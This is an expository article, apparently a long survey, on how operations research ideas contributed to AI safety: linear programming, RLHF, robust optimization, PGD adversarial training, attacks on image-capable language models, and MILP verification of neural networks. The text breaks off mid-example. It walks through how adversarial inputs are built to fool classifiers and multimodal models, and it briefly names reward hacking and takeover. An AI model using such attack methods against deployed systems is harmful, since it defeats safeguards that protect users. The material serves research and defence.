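# What operations research and optimization have contributed to AI safety

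## Operations research, AI safety and what counts as a contribution

Operations research (OR) is the mathematical study of how to make good decisions under constraints and uncertainty, such as how to schedule airline crews, route trucks and set stock levels. Its methods include optimization, queueing theory, simulation and decision analysis. AI safety, in the broadest sense, is work to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The two fields developed separately, but safety researchers have repeatedly used ideas that OR researchers developed or also use. Six of these ideas are robust optimization (choosing the decision with the best worst-case outcome), mixed-integer programming (optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers), constrained Markov decision processes (step-by-step planning with a limit on harm), fairness constraints on learning, distributionally robust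 optimization (guarding against a change in the data) and the optimizer's curse (the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than expected). How much each has contributed to AI safety depends on how one defines "operations research", "safety" and "contribution", none of which has a settled meaning.

### From radar to linear programming

Operations research (OR) got its name in Britain shortly before the Second World War, when "operational research" distinguished scientists' work on how the Royal Air Force should use radar in combat from the development of radar in laboratories. By 1941 the term covered any research that helped officers plan operations, according to *The Origins of OR*, a history page from INFORMS, the field's main professional society. Much of that research was data collection and basic statistics. The historian William Thomas also finds little mathematical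 modelling in it in OR/MS Today's *Useful history of operations research* (2015). The main methods taught in OR courses today became part of the field in the 1950s. Thomas notes that only search theory began as part of OR, while linear programming, inventory theory and queueing theory began outside it.

Linear programming grew out of military planning. In 1946 George Dantzig was mathematical adviser to the US Air Force Comptroller, and colleagues challenged him to mechanize the planning of deployments, training and supply. As Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalls, his first model contained no goal. Planners chose among an astronomical number of workable plans by following ground rules from those in authority. He illustrates the difficulty with 70 men and 70 jobs. There are 70! ways to assign them, more than 10¹⁰⁰, and an Earth full of fast computers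 running since the Big Bang could not have gone through them all. In mid-1947 Dantzig made the goal explicit, as a quantity to minimize, and that summer he proposed the simplex method, which moves from one corner of the set of workable plans to a better neighbouring corner. By 1981 a mainframe with standard simplex software needed about a second for the 70 jobs. ("Programming" had nothing to do with computers at first: a program was the military's word for a plan or schedule.)

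Richard Bellman began working on multistage decisions in 1949 at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. This work produced dynamic programming. In the autobiographical excerpts collected in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002), he describes the idea that a solution is a policy, a rule for what the decision-maker should do, and not just a set of numbers. The same work led him to Markov decision processes, in which each action brings a reward and moves the system, partly by chance, into a new state. "Policy" and "Markov decision process" are now common terms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward.

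Bellman eventually realized that a policy was also the mathematical form of what control engineers called feedback, and admitted he should have seen it several years earlier. INFORMS now puts both subjects under one heading, *Dynamic Programming/Optimal Control*. OR has no clear boundary with statistics either. Dantzig, for example, worked on Lagrange multipliers in his thesis under the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Sodhi and Tang (2010), in *A Long View of Research and Practice in Operations Research*, trace OR to military operations, economics and computer science. OR's connection with AI is also old. Wasserkrug, Cheriyan and colleagues (2025), in *A Prominent Role for INFORMS in the Age of AI*, list OR among the disciplines on which AI has built, along with philosophy, logic, statistics and economics.

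### Objectives, constraints and prices

Suppose a relief depot has large trucks, which carry 5 tonnes each, and small ones, which carry 2. A large truck needs two drivers and three barrels of fuel, and a small one needs one driver and one barrel. The depot has 10 drivers and 12 barrels. The objective is the quantity to maximize, here the tonnes delivered. The limits on drivers and fuel are constraints, conditions that a plan must satisfy however well it does on the objective. A plan that satisfies them all is a feasible solution. Three trucks of each kind are feasible and deliver 21 tonnes. Four large trucks and two small ones would deliver 24 tonnes but need 14 barrels, so that plan is infeasible. The best feasible plan is two large trucks and six small ones, which deliver 22 tonnes.

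With L large trucks and S small ones, the whole problem fits on a line:

maximize 5L + 2S, subject to 2L + S ≤ 10, 3L + S ≤ 12, and L, S ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, because the objective and the constraints only add up fixed multiples of the unknowns. The answer happens to be a whole number of trucks. If whole trucks were required from the start, the problem would be an integer program, or a mixed-integer program if only some of the unknowns had to be whole. This classification comes from INFORMS's *Optimization/Mathematical Programming*. Both types are usually much harder to solve than linear programs.

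With an eleventh driver, the depot could use one large truck and nine small ones, raising its best delivery from 22 tonnes to 23. This gain of one tonne per extra driver is the Lagrange multiplier of the driver constraint. A multiplier measures how much the best result improves when a constraint is relaxed by one unit. Multipliers can also turn a constraint into a penalty, which is the more important use in machine learning.

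A factory owner who runs a smoky furnace for x hours a day earns 10x − x² thousand dollars. With no restrictions, she runs it for 5 hours and earns 25. The town then caps use at 3 hours, and her profit falls to 21. At the cap, more running would add profit at a rate of 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 per hour, so the multiplier is 4. If the town instead charges her 4 per hour, she maximizes 10x − x² − 4x and again chooses 3 hours. Other charges don't reproduce the cap. At 2 per hour she runs the furnace for 4 hours, which exceeds the old limit, and at 6 she runs it for 2 hours and forgoes profit that the cap would have allowed. (A cap of 6 hours would have a multiplier of zero, since she never wanted to run the furnace that long.) Someone who picks a penalty by feel therefore doesn't know what limit it sets.

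When deliveries are uncertain, the planner also has to choose an objective. Say the depot can send 22 tonnes over a bridge that floods one day in ten, when nothing gets through, or 18 tonnes by a longer road that is always open. The bridge is better on average, at 19.8 tonnes, but the road is better in the worst case because it still delivers 18 tonnes when the bridge is flooded. OR has standard tools for both objectives. Stochastic optimization commonly works with averages over known probabilities, and robust optimization with the worst case. The right choice for the depot depends on whether the town can survive a day without food, which no algorithm can determine.

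### Loss, training and human feedback

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The simplest network has a single weight w and multiplies its input by w. If the right output for the input 2 is 6, the squared-error loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. Raising w by one tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6, reduces the loss to 0.64. Real training repeats such steps over billions of weights, with a new batch of examples each time. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.

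In OR terms, ordinary training minimizes average loss with no constraints on behaviour. A network can therefore reach a low average loss and still fail badly on a few inputs. Training can make a harmful output unlikely, but it does not rule it out. When the simplex method finds an optimum, it also yields a certificate, which is a proof that no feasible plan is better. A training run yields no such certificate and stops when its engineers judge the result good enough or the budget runs out.

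A language model trained only to predict text will continue insulting text just as it continues polite text, so developers train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. Developers start from a model that already predicts text well, and usually tune it on good answers that people wrote. They keep a frozen copy, the starting model.
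2. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is a learned function that gives each answer a score, as a prediction of how much people would like it. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of 2 points means a preference of about 88%.
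4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that its answers score well, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The quantity that the fourth step maximizes is the average, over requests and the model's own answers, of

reward − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability under the starting model).

If the starting model gave an answer a probability of 1% and the tuned model gives it 8%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.08. With β at 0.5, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 1.04 points. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on comparisons among only certain kinds of answers, and its scores become unreliable far from them. β has the form of a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of drift from the starting model, though developers often choose it by experiment instead of deriving it from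 a stated limit on drift.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, which is why RLHF has people compare answers. They also mention related methods, such as direct preference optimization, which tunes a model on preferences without reinforcement learning.

### What safety and alignment cover

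Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad sense of AI safety, in which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, including work on bias and privacy. They show that many researchers and organizations instead reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, while others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. The technical agenda goes back largely to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarizes that agenda as five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers meant), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check), safe exploration (learning by trial without doing damage) and robustness when the data change. An OR researcher would recognize several of these, such as safe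 exploration, which looks like sequential decision-making under a constraint.

"Alignment" is just as ambiguous. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in the position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three uses: a system reliably does the tasks people give it; its effects in society are not harmful; or a very capable future system does not pursue goals that lead it to take control from humans. They date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in discussions of takeover. By 2022 OpenAI was using the word for everyday conduct. In its paper on InstructGPT, a language model tuned with RLHF, it described models with untruthful, toxic or unhelpful output as "not aligned with their users". The uses can conflict. Reducing a model's factual errors makes it more reliable, but Jha and colleagues observe that someone worried about takeover may object to making it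 more competent.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues against treating alignment as a part of safety at all, since a system can meet its designers' intent and still do harm. In OR terms, a plan can score well on its objective and still violate a constraint that nobody wrote down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates defining a system's purpose from building the system and from verifying that it works as specified. OR methods work best in the later stages, once an objective exists, but writing down the objective and constraints is the hard part. Asked why mathematics could not handle the problems of society, Bellman answered in part that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

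Mainstream alignment work is narrower than safety. It consists of the methods that leading AI developers and alignment researchers use to make general-purpose models behave as intended, and RLHF is the standard example. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides a rough census of published work. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 on safety. Of these, 35% were on interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), 19% on red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its failures) and 18% on alignment training. The labels are based only on titles and abstracts, and developers' in-house work may look different.

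The definitions behind that count matter more here than the percentages. Silva and Oduro class the robustness of narrow systems as reliability and discrimination as ethics, following a split between safety and ethics research. Under their scheme, neither a mathematical proof about a small image classifier nor a fairness constraint on a lending model would count as safety. Both count in the broad sense of safety, which is more useful for asking what OR has contributed. Whether a method also reaches mainstream alignment work is a separate and harder test.

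### Three grades of contribution

The strongest grade is direct transfer, in which OR researchers do the work or others do it with OR tools. The evidence is the authors' departments and earlier publications, or code that passes the problem to an optimization solver. The middle grade is a borrowed formulation, which researchers from another field cite from OR and use in their method. Citing it only in a survey of related work is not enough. The weakest grade is parallel development, in which a similar idea arises without a traceable link to OR. OR may still help explain such an idea, but should not be credited with it.

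The evidence that a contribution came from operations research is rarely clear. Dantzig trained under a statistician, did his early work for the Air Force and later wrote from a department of operations research, so his affiliation depends on the year. Citations miss ideas that have become common knowledge. Researchers use Lagrange multipliers, for example, without citing the eighteenth-century mathematician they are named after. A solver in a paper's code shows where the tool came from, but not who thought of the problem.

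Many ideas also have several origins, including linear programming, the founding method of modern OR. Dorfman (1984) counts three independent discoveries between 1939 and 1947, by Leonid Kantorovich in the Soviet Union, the Dutch economist Tjalling Koopmans and then Dantzig. Kantorovich's version, which used what he called resolving multipliers, remained virtually unknown in the West until 1956, according to INFORMS. Tracing ideas back to their origins can also give a field too much credit. Reinforcement learning uses Markov decision processes and policies, so a generous historian could credit OR with all of RLHF, and a control theorist could make much the same claim for control theory.

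Each case therefore ends with a grade for the particular formulation that safety researchers used, not for its distant precursors. The grade can also vary by setting, so an idea may get a higher grade for small image classifiers than for language models.

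## Robust optimization and training against adversarial inputs

An optimal plan often uses all of its resources, so a small error in the data can make it unworkable. The relief depot's best plan, two large trucks and six small ones, burns exactly the 12 barrels of fuel available. If bad roads raise consumption by a fifth, the same plan needs 14.4 barrels. Robust optimization avoids this by planning for the worst case in an uncertainty set, which contains all the possible data values for which the plan must work. Here the set covers fuel consumption from normal to 20% above normal. At the worst rate a large truck burns 3.6 barrels and a small one 1.2, and the best plan is ten small trucks, which deliver 20 tonnes. This is 2 tonnes less than the original plan, but the new plan works at every rate in the set. The depot gives up less if the set is smaller. If only the large trucks' consumption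 were uncertain, one large truck and eight small ones would deliver 21 tonnes.

### Worst cases in operations research

Robust optimization dates from a short note in *Operations Research*, Soyster (1973), *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. An ordinary linear program gives each activity a fixed column of numbers, such as the drivers and fuel that one truck needs. Soyster replaced each column with a set of possible columns and accepted only plans that stay within the available resources for every combination of columns from those sets. OR researchers largely ignored the note for more than twenty years.

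Interest in robust optimization revived in the late 1990s. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) set out a general theory and describe Soyster's version as the most conservative form of the approach. While writing the paper, they learned that Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues were developing the same approach. They also credit work outside OR in robust control, the design of controllers that still work when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Engineers in that field already used the same notion of a feasible solution.

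Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's best example is a cantilever arm, a frame of thin bars fixed at one end. The standard design problem distributes a fixed volume of material among the bars so that the arm bends as little as possible under a known load. They measured bending by compliance, the energy that the bent frame stores, and scaled it so that the optimal arm had a compliance of 1. A force a tenth of the design load, applied in an unexpected place, raised the compliance to more than 3,000. They then added all such small forces to the uncertainty set and solved the problem again. The new arm had a compliance of at most 1.003 under the small forces and 1.0024 under the design load, only 0.24% above the optimum.

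A robust constraint is infinitely many constraints, one for each point in the uncertainty set, and the main achievement of the 1990s work was to make such problems solvable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that a linear program with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set can be rewritten as another type of problem that standard algorithms solve efficiently. They also proved that the robust version is NP-hard for some other combinations of problem and set, so an efficient general method for those is unlikely to exist. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) shows how much computing time a convenient set can save. On a portfolio problem with ten assets, a laptop solved 600 robust versions in under ten minutes, while eight versions that used exact probabilities took about 5.2 hours. In tests that altered the past returns at random by up to 2%,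 at least one of the robust approaches always beat the exact solution.

### Attacks on a linear classifier

A classifier can fail in the same way as the cantilever arm if its inputs differ slightly from those it was fitted to. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and takes the label from the sign of the total. Its margin on an example is this total, with the sign flipped if the correct label is negative, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

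Take the weights (3, −1, 2) and the input (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), whose correct label is positive. The margin is 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0. An attacker may change each of the three numbers by at most ε. The most damaging choice lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one, which reduces the margin by

ε × (|3| + |−1| + |2|) = 6ε.

With ε = 0.1, the attacked input is (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) and the margin falls to 0.4. With ε = 0.2 it falls to −0.2, and the label flips. The drop in the margin grows with the sum of the absolute weights, so it can be large when there are many inputs. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If the weights averaged only 0.01 in absolute value, an attack that changed every number by 8/255, which is hard to see, would lower the margin by 0.96.

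Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, connected this calculation to a method already in wide use. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that assigns a loss of 1 minus the margin whenever the margin is below 1, and usually adds a penalty on the size of the weights. This penalty is a form of regularization, usually justified as a way to keep the classifier simple. Xu and colleagues proved that robust optimization produces exactly the same penalty. In their model, an adversary divides a fixed total budget of disturbance among the training examples. If no line separates the two classes perfectly, some example is already on the wrong side, and every unit of disturbance applied to it raises the loss by the full amount that the weights allow. No other division of the budget does more damage, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary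 loss plus the budget times the size of the weights. With a budget of 0.1, measured by the largest change to any input number, the penalty for the weights above would be 0.6.

The shared budget matters to the proof. Earlier robust classifiers gave each example its own budget, which Xu and colleagues considered too pessimistic because it let the worst happen to all examples at once. Their objection is fair for measurement noise but less convincing for attackers such as spammers, whom they also mention, since a spammer can alter every message. Researchers returned to separate budgets when they took up neural networks.

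### The min-max problem for neural networks

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that networks misclassify images with changes that people can barely see. These altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues built such examples cheaply, by moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and mixed them into the training data. They already described their procedure informally as a min-max problem. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived a similar procedure from robust optimization, with a small neighbourhood of each training example as its uncertainty set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then made the problem the centre of a much more demanding training method:

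minimize over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change, which must lie in the uncertainty set S. In most of this work S is a box that allows each pixel to move by at most ε. The maximization inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimization outside them is the training.

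For a linear classifier the worst δ follows directly from the signs of the weights. For a network the loss bends in complicated ways as the image changes, so Mądry and colleagues search for a bad δ with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point in the box around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss.
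3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Move any pixel that has left the box back to the nearest edge (the projection), and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the outer step treats the attacked image as an ordinary training example, keeping the correct label and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on it. With seven rounds of attack, each training step needs about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

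Shaham and colleagues had used a single round. On the handwritten digits in MNIST, their best network correctly classified 79.96% of 1,203 adversarial examples, though they had made those examples to fool a different, ordinary network. Accuracy on unaltered digits rose slightly, from 99.09% to 99.33%, which they had expected because they viewed robustness as regularization. Mądry and colleagues objected that the paper tested new attacks only with the one-step method. They also pointed out that it reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could really reach that accuracy.

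### Danskin's theorem and where it fails

The outer step computes the gradient with the attack held fixed, even though the worst attack changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this gives the correct gradient of the worst-case loss. For example, suppose the loss is wδ − δ²/2, where w is the weight and δ is the attack. At w = 3, the worst attack is δ = 3. With δ held at 3, the loss rises by 3 per unit of w. The worst-case loss is w²/2, and its slope at w = 3 is also 3. The two slopes agree because δ already maximizes the loss, so a small change in δ makes almost no difference.

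The theorem requires a loss that changes smoothly with the weights and an attack that is the worst possible. But the usual building blocks of neural networks have kinks where the slope jumps, and PGD finds a local peak that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink, and that a local peak is still the worst attack within some smaller region, so training against it makes some progress. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) weakens the second argument. It states a version of the theorem that allows for kinks but still needs an optimal attack, and shows that a merely plausible attack can produce a gradient of zero, at which training stalls.

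A more basic difficulty is that when two attacks are equally bad, training against only one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose each attack gives a loss of 1. Raising the first weight by a tiny amount t changes the two losses by +t and −2t, and raising the second weight by t adds t to both. A training step based only on the first attack lowers both weights by t. This reduces the loss under that attack by 2t but raises the loss under the other by t, so the worst-case loss becomes 1 + t. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses.

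Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at a worst attack always lowers the worst-case loss. They proved that a step along the gradient raises this loss and inferred that the opposite step lowers it, which need not hold when several attacks tie for the highest loss. In 2023 Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, in which the step against the gradient raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. They proposed a corrected method that combines the gradients from several attacks, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to apply it to text classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the corrected method made networks robust faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training gave better results on networks with common components,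 and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

Adversarial training may also fail to converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that alternating between the best attack and the best defence may never converge, even for a linear classifier with a unique robust solution. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) used Lagrange multipliers to update the weights and the attacks together, and proved that their method converges when the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the attack. They note that deep networks satisfy neither condition.

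The case for PGD training is therefore mostly experimental. For each of several test images, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points and found many separate peaks, nearly all with similar losses. This suggests that a much worse attack is hard to find with gradients, though it doesn't show that none exists. Optimization researchers in the 1990s might have found this unsatisfying, since Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required the problem to be efficiently solvable. According to Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, OR researchers value convergence guarantees and closeness to the optimum, while machine learning researchers care more about scale and performance on new data.

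### Accuracy under attack and its price

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and trained against 40 steps of PGD. Their network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits, and 89.3% under their strongest test, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. The same network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits, but only 6.4% under a one-step attack.

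CIFAR-10 was harder. The experiments on it allowed colour values to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 and compared three ways of training the same large network.

| Training method | No attack | One-step attack | 20-round PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against seven-round PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

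The middle row is a good argument for solving the inner maximization carefully. The network trained on one-step attacks resisted them almost perfectly but failed on every image against a stronger attack. The one-step method produces such a narrow range of adversarial examples that the network had learned to handle only those. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

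Researchers still study the one-step method because it takes little compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs, much as in the middle row of the table. With a safeguard that monitors training, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided the collapse, and accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks averaged 50.45%. A multi-step method did better but took several times as much compute.

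*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public catalogue that tests defences with one standard set of attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack, up from 45.8%, with the same limit of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used. Without an attack, its accuracy was 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it made about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Across all 98 models in that category, accuracy without an attack averaged 87.49%, about 7.6 percentage points less than ordinary training achieves on the same or similar network designs. This comparison is fairer to adversarial training, because some of the gap to the best ordinary model comes from differences in design. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the corresponding loss averaged 8.5 points.

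The linear classifier shows how such a trade-off can arise. Changing the weights from (3, −1, 2) to (2, 0, 1), which ignore the middle input, lowers the margin on the unaltered example from 1.0 to 0.8. Under an attack with ε = 0.2, the same change raises the margin from −0.2 to 0.2, so the classifier now gives the correct answer. The middle input carried some useful evidence, but it also gave the attacker another way to reduce the margin. A robust classifier gives up such evidence, even though classifying unaltered images correctly sometimes requires it. The slight gain in accuracy that Shaham and colleagues found did not carry over to the stronger attacks used in later work.

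### Attackers who leave the box

One objection is that real attackers don't keep to the uncertainty set. Someone who wants an image filter to miss a banned picture can rotate it, recolour it or cover part of it, and needn't limit the change in each pixel to 8. The forces in the cantilever problem aren't chosen to defeat the design, but an attacker who knows the uncertainty set can choose something outside it. Even on MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network dropped sharply for changes just beyond the limit of 0.3 used in training.

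Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on altered images. The changes could be any size as long as the subject stayed recognizable, and included coloured geometric masks, other objects placed in the picture and shifts in artistic style. Six people averaged over 93% accuracy on masked images at every level of difficulty, while most of the models tested alongside them did much worse as the masks grew more opaque. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on some of the masks, the networks learned to handle a new mask shape but not new colours. The training had in effect enlarged the uncertainty set, but an attacker could still use changes outside it.

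The box also includes some changes that alter what a person sees. Zimmerli and colleagues cite an estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images inside the box fool people as well. Since the box also leaves out many harmless changes, it only roughly approximates the set of changes that shouldn't matter.

One reply is to train against several sets at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) does this for several ways of measuring a small change, so that the inner step searches for the worst attack of any permitted type. This helps against those types, but it doesn't settle the objection, because someone still has to choose them, and each added type makes training harder.

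Mądry and colleagues have a better answer, which is that a defence without a stated set promises nothing definite. A designer who blocks only known attacks can't say what the next one will do, whereas a network with a low worst-case loss over S resists every attack in S, including attacks that nobody has invented. They agree that S should eventually reflect human perception more closely. The argument is sound for the true worst case, but PGD measures only the worst attack it happens to find. A score of 45.8% under PGD is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a stronger search may lower it. (To prove that no attack in the set succeeds takes exact verification, for which researchers have used mixed-integer programming.)

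Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) question the min-max problem itself. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, they argue that algorithms based on it have not produced enough robustness, and they propose a game in which the attacker's gain is not exactly the defender's loss. This would keep the two-player structure but give up the single worst-case objective that adversarial training took from robust optimization.

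Robustness to small, bounded input changes is best seen as a minimum requirement for safety. A model without it is unlikely to withstand a determined attacker, but having it shows only that the model resists one kind of attack.

### From pixels to language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while an extensive rewrite can preserve it. An attacker who adds 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ options, about as many as there are ways to assign Dantzig's 70 men to 70 jobs. Because tokens are separate symbols, the attacker can't gradually change one into another the way PGD adjusts pixel brightness.

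The most direct form of adversarial training for language models has people or programs search for requests that draw out harmful answers, and then trains the model to refuse them. It follows the same cycle of attack and repair, but the search covers only a small part of the possible text. Latent adversarial training makes the problem continuous again. As a language model processes a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The inner step adds a small disturbance δ to the activations, chosen to make the desired answer, such as a refusal, as unlikely as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway:

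minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum over small δ of loss(θ, activations + δ, desired answer) ].

Gradients work on activations just as they do on images, but the uncertainty set is hard to interpret. A given δ may not correspond to any possible text, in which case the model is trained against an impossible attack. A cleverly written request may also move the activations further than the set allowed during training. If the set is too large, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests, which is another form of the loss of accuracy seen in image classifiers.

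Many current language models also accept images, and the original method applies to those inputs almost unchanged. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared three related models that answer questions about pictures. Under attack on one standard test, the model without adversarial training answered 0% of the questions correctly, the one with an adversarially trained image component answered 23%, and the one with much more extensive adversarial training answered 61%.

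McDonald and colleagues mainly studied a newer defence, in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that longer reasoning pushed the success rate of several text attacks towards zero. But against a set of attacked images, the most reasoning tested only reduced the success rate from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model can follow its safety instructions under an attack only if it already resists that attack to some degree. To check, they added an instruction to ignore text inside an image and measured how hard it was for an attacker to force a chosen reply. The instruction did not protect the model without adversarial training and made little difference to the one with moderate adversarial training. For the most robust model, the attacker's loss (higher means a less successful attack) rose from 12.4 to 21.1. Each figure averages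 only two runs, so the pattern matters more than the exact sizes. The attacks could change pixels twice as much as those in the most robust model's training, which suggests that some of the benefit extends beyond the uncertainty set.

They found a similar pattern in a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. More reasoning gave little protection until they adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, and then it helped considerably. Adversarial training may therefore be more useful as a foundation for other defences than as a complete defence. However, this evidence comes from attacks through images, and results for text may be less favourable. Zimmerli and colleagues summarize research on language models which found that larger models were not consistently more robust and that, for a fixed model size, extra computing power currently helps attackers more than defenders.

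### A borrowed formulation

The citations show that OR had a real but limited influence on adversarial training. Shaham and colleagues cite the 2009 textbook *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues, and the proof by Xu and colleagues. They build their training loss from uncertainty sets. Mądry and colleagues cite Shaham and colleagues and the same textbook, but trace the min-max formulation back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on it from 1939. Neither paper cites Soyster. Adversarial training began in machine learning before either paper, and robust optimization later gave it a precise statement of its goal, along with a reason to replace one-step attacks with stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, training on stronger attacks raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0.0% to 45.8%.

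Robust optimization's contribution to adversarial training for image classifiers counts as a borrowed formulation. The work of Xu and colleagues comes closer to direct transfer, since one of them, Caramanis, also co-wrote the main survey of robust optimization. But that work was mostly about how well classifiers generalize, and safety researchers used it as background. Language models that take images and latent adversarial training also borrow the formulation, but indirectly. McDonald and colleagues, for example, credit adversarial training to Goodfellow and Mądry. Training a model to refuse harmful requests that testers happen to find counts at most as parallel development, because it has no stated uncertainty set or worst-case objective.

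## Mixed-integer programming and proofs about neural networks

When projected gradient descent (PGD) fails to fool a classifier, another attack may still succeed. Neural network verification can prove whether any attack could. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of allowed inputs and a property the output should have, such as "the label is still 7". It either finds an allowed input that breaks the property, called a counterexample, or proves that there is none. The set usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one, but for many networks the question is equivalent to a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). OR researchers have worked on solving such programs since the 1950s.

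### Encoding a network exactly

Most of a network's arithmetic is already linear. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, which a linear program can represent directly. The difficulty is the function that the unit then applies to this total, v. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0:

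ReLU(v) = max(0, v).

This function is linear on either side of zero, so one yes-or-no variable, a, is enough to record which side applies. If v always lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, these constraints describe the unit's output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ v − l × (1 − a), with a = 0 or 1.

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second allows this only if v isn't positive. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal v, and the first allows this only if v isn't negative. The encoding is therefore exact. A unit whose bounds are both negative is always off, and one whose bounds are both positive is always on, so neither needs a binary variable.

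A verifier writes these constraints for every unit, then adds the limits on the input and a constraint requiring the property to fail. Any feasible solution is a counterexample. If the program is infeasible, the property holds for every allowed input.

### Relaxation, branching and cuts

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which each lie between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

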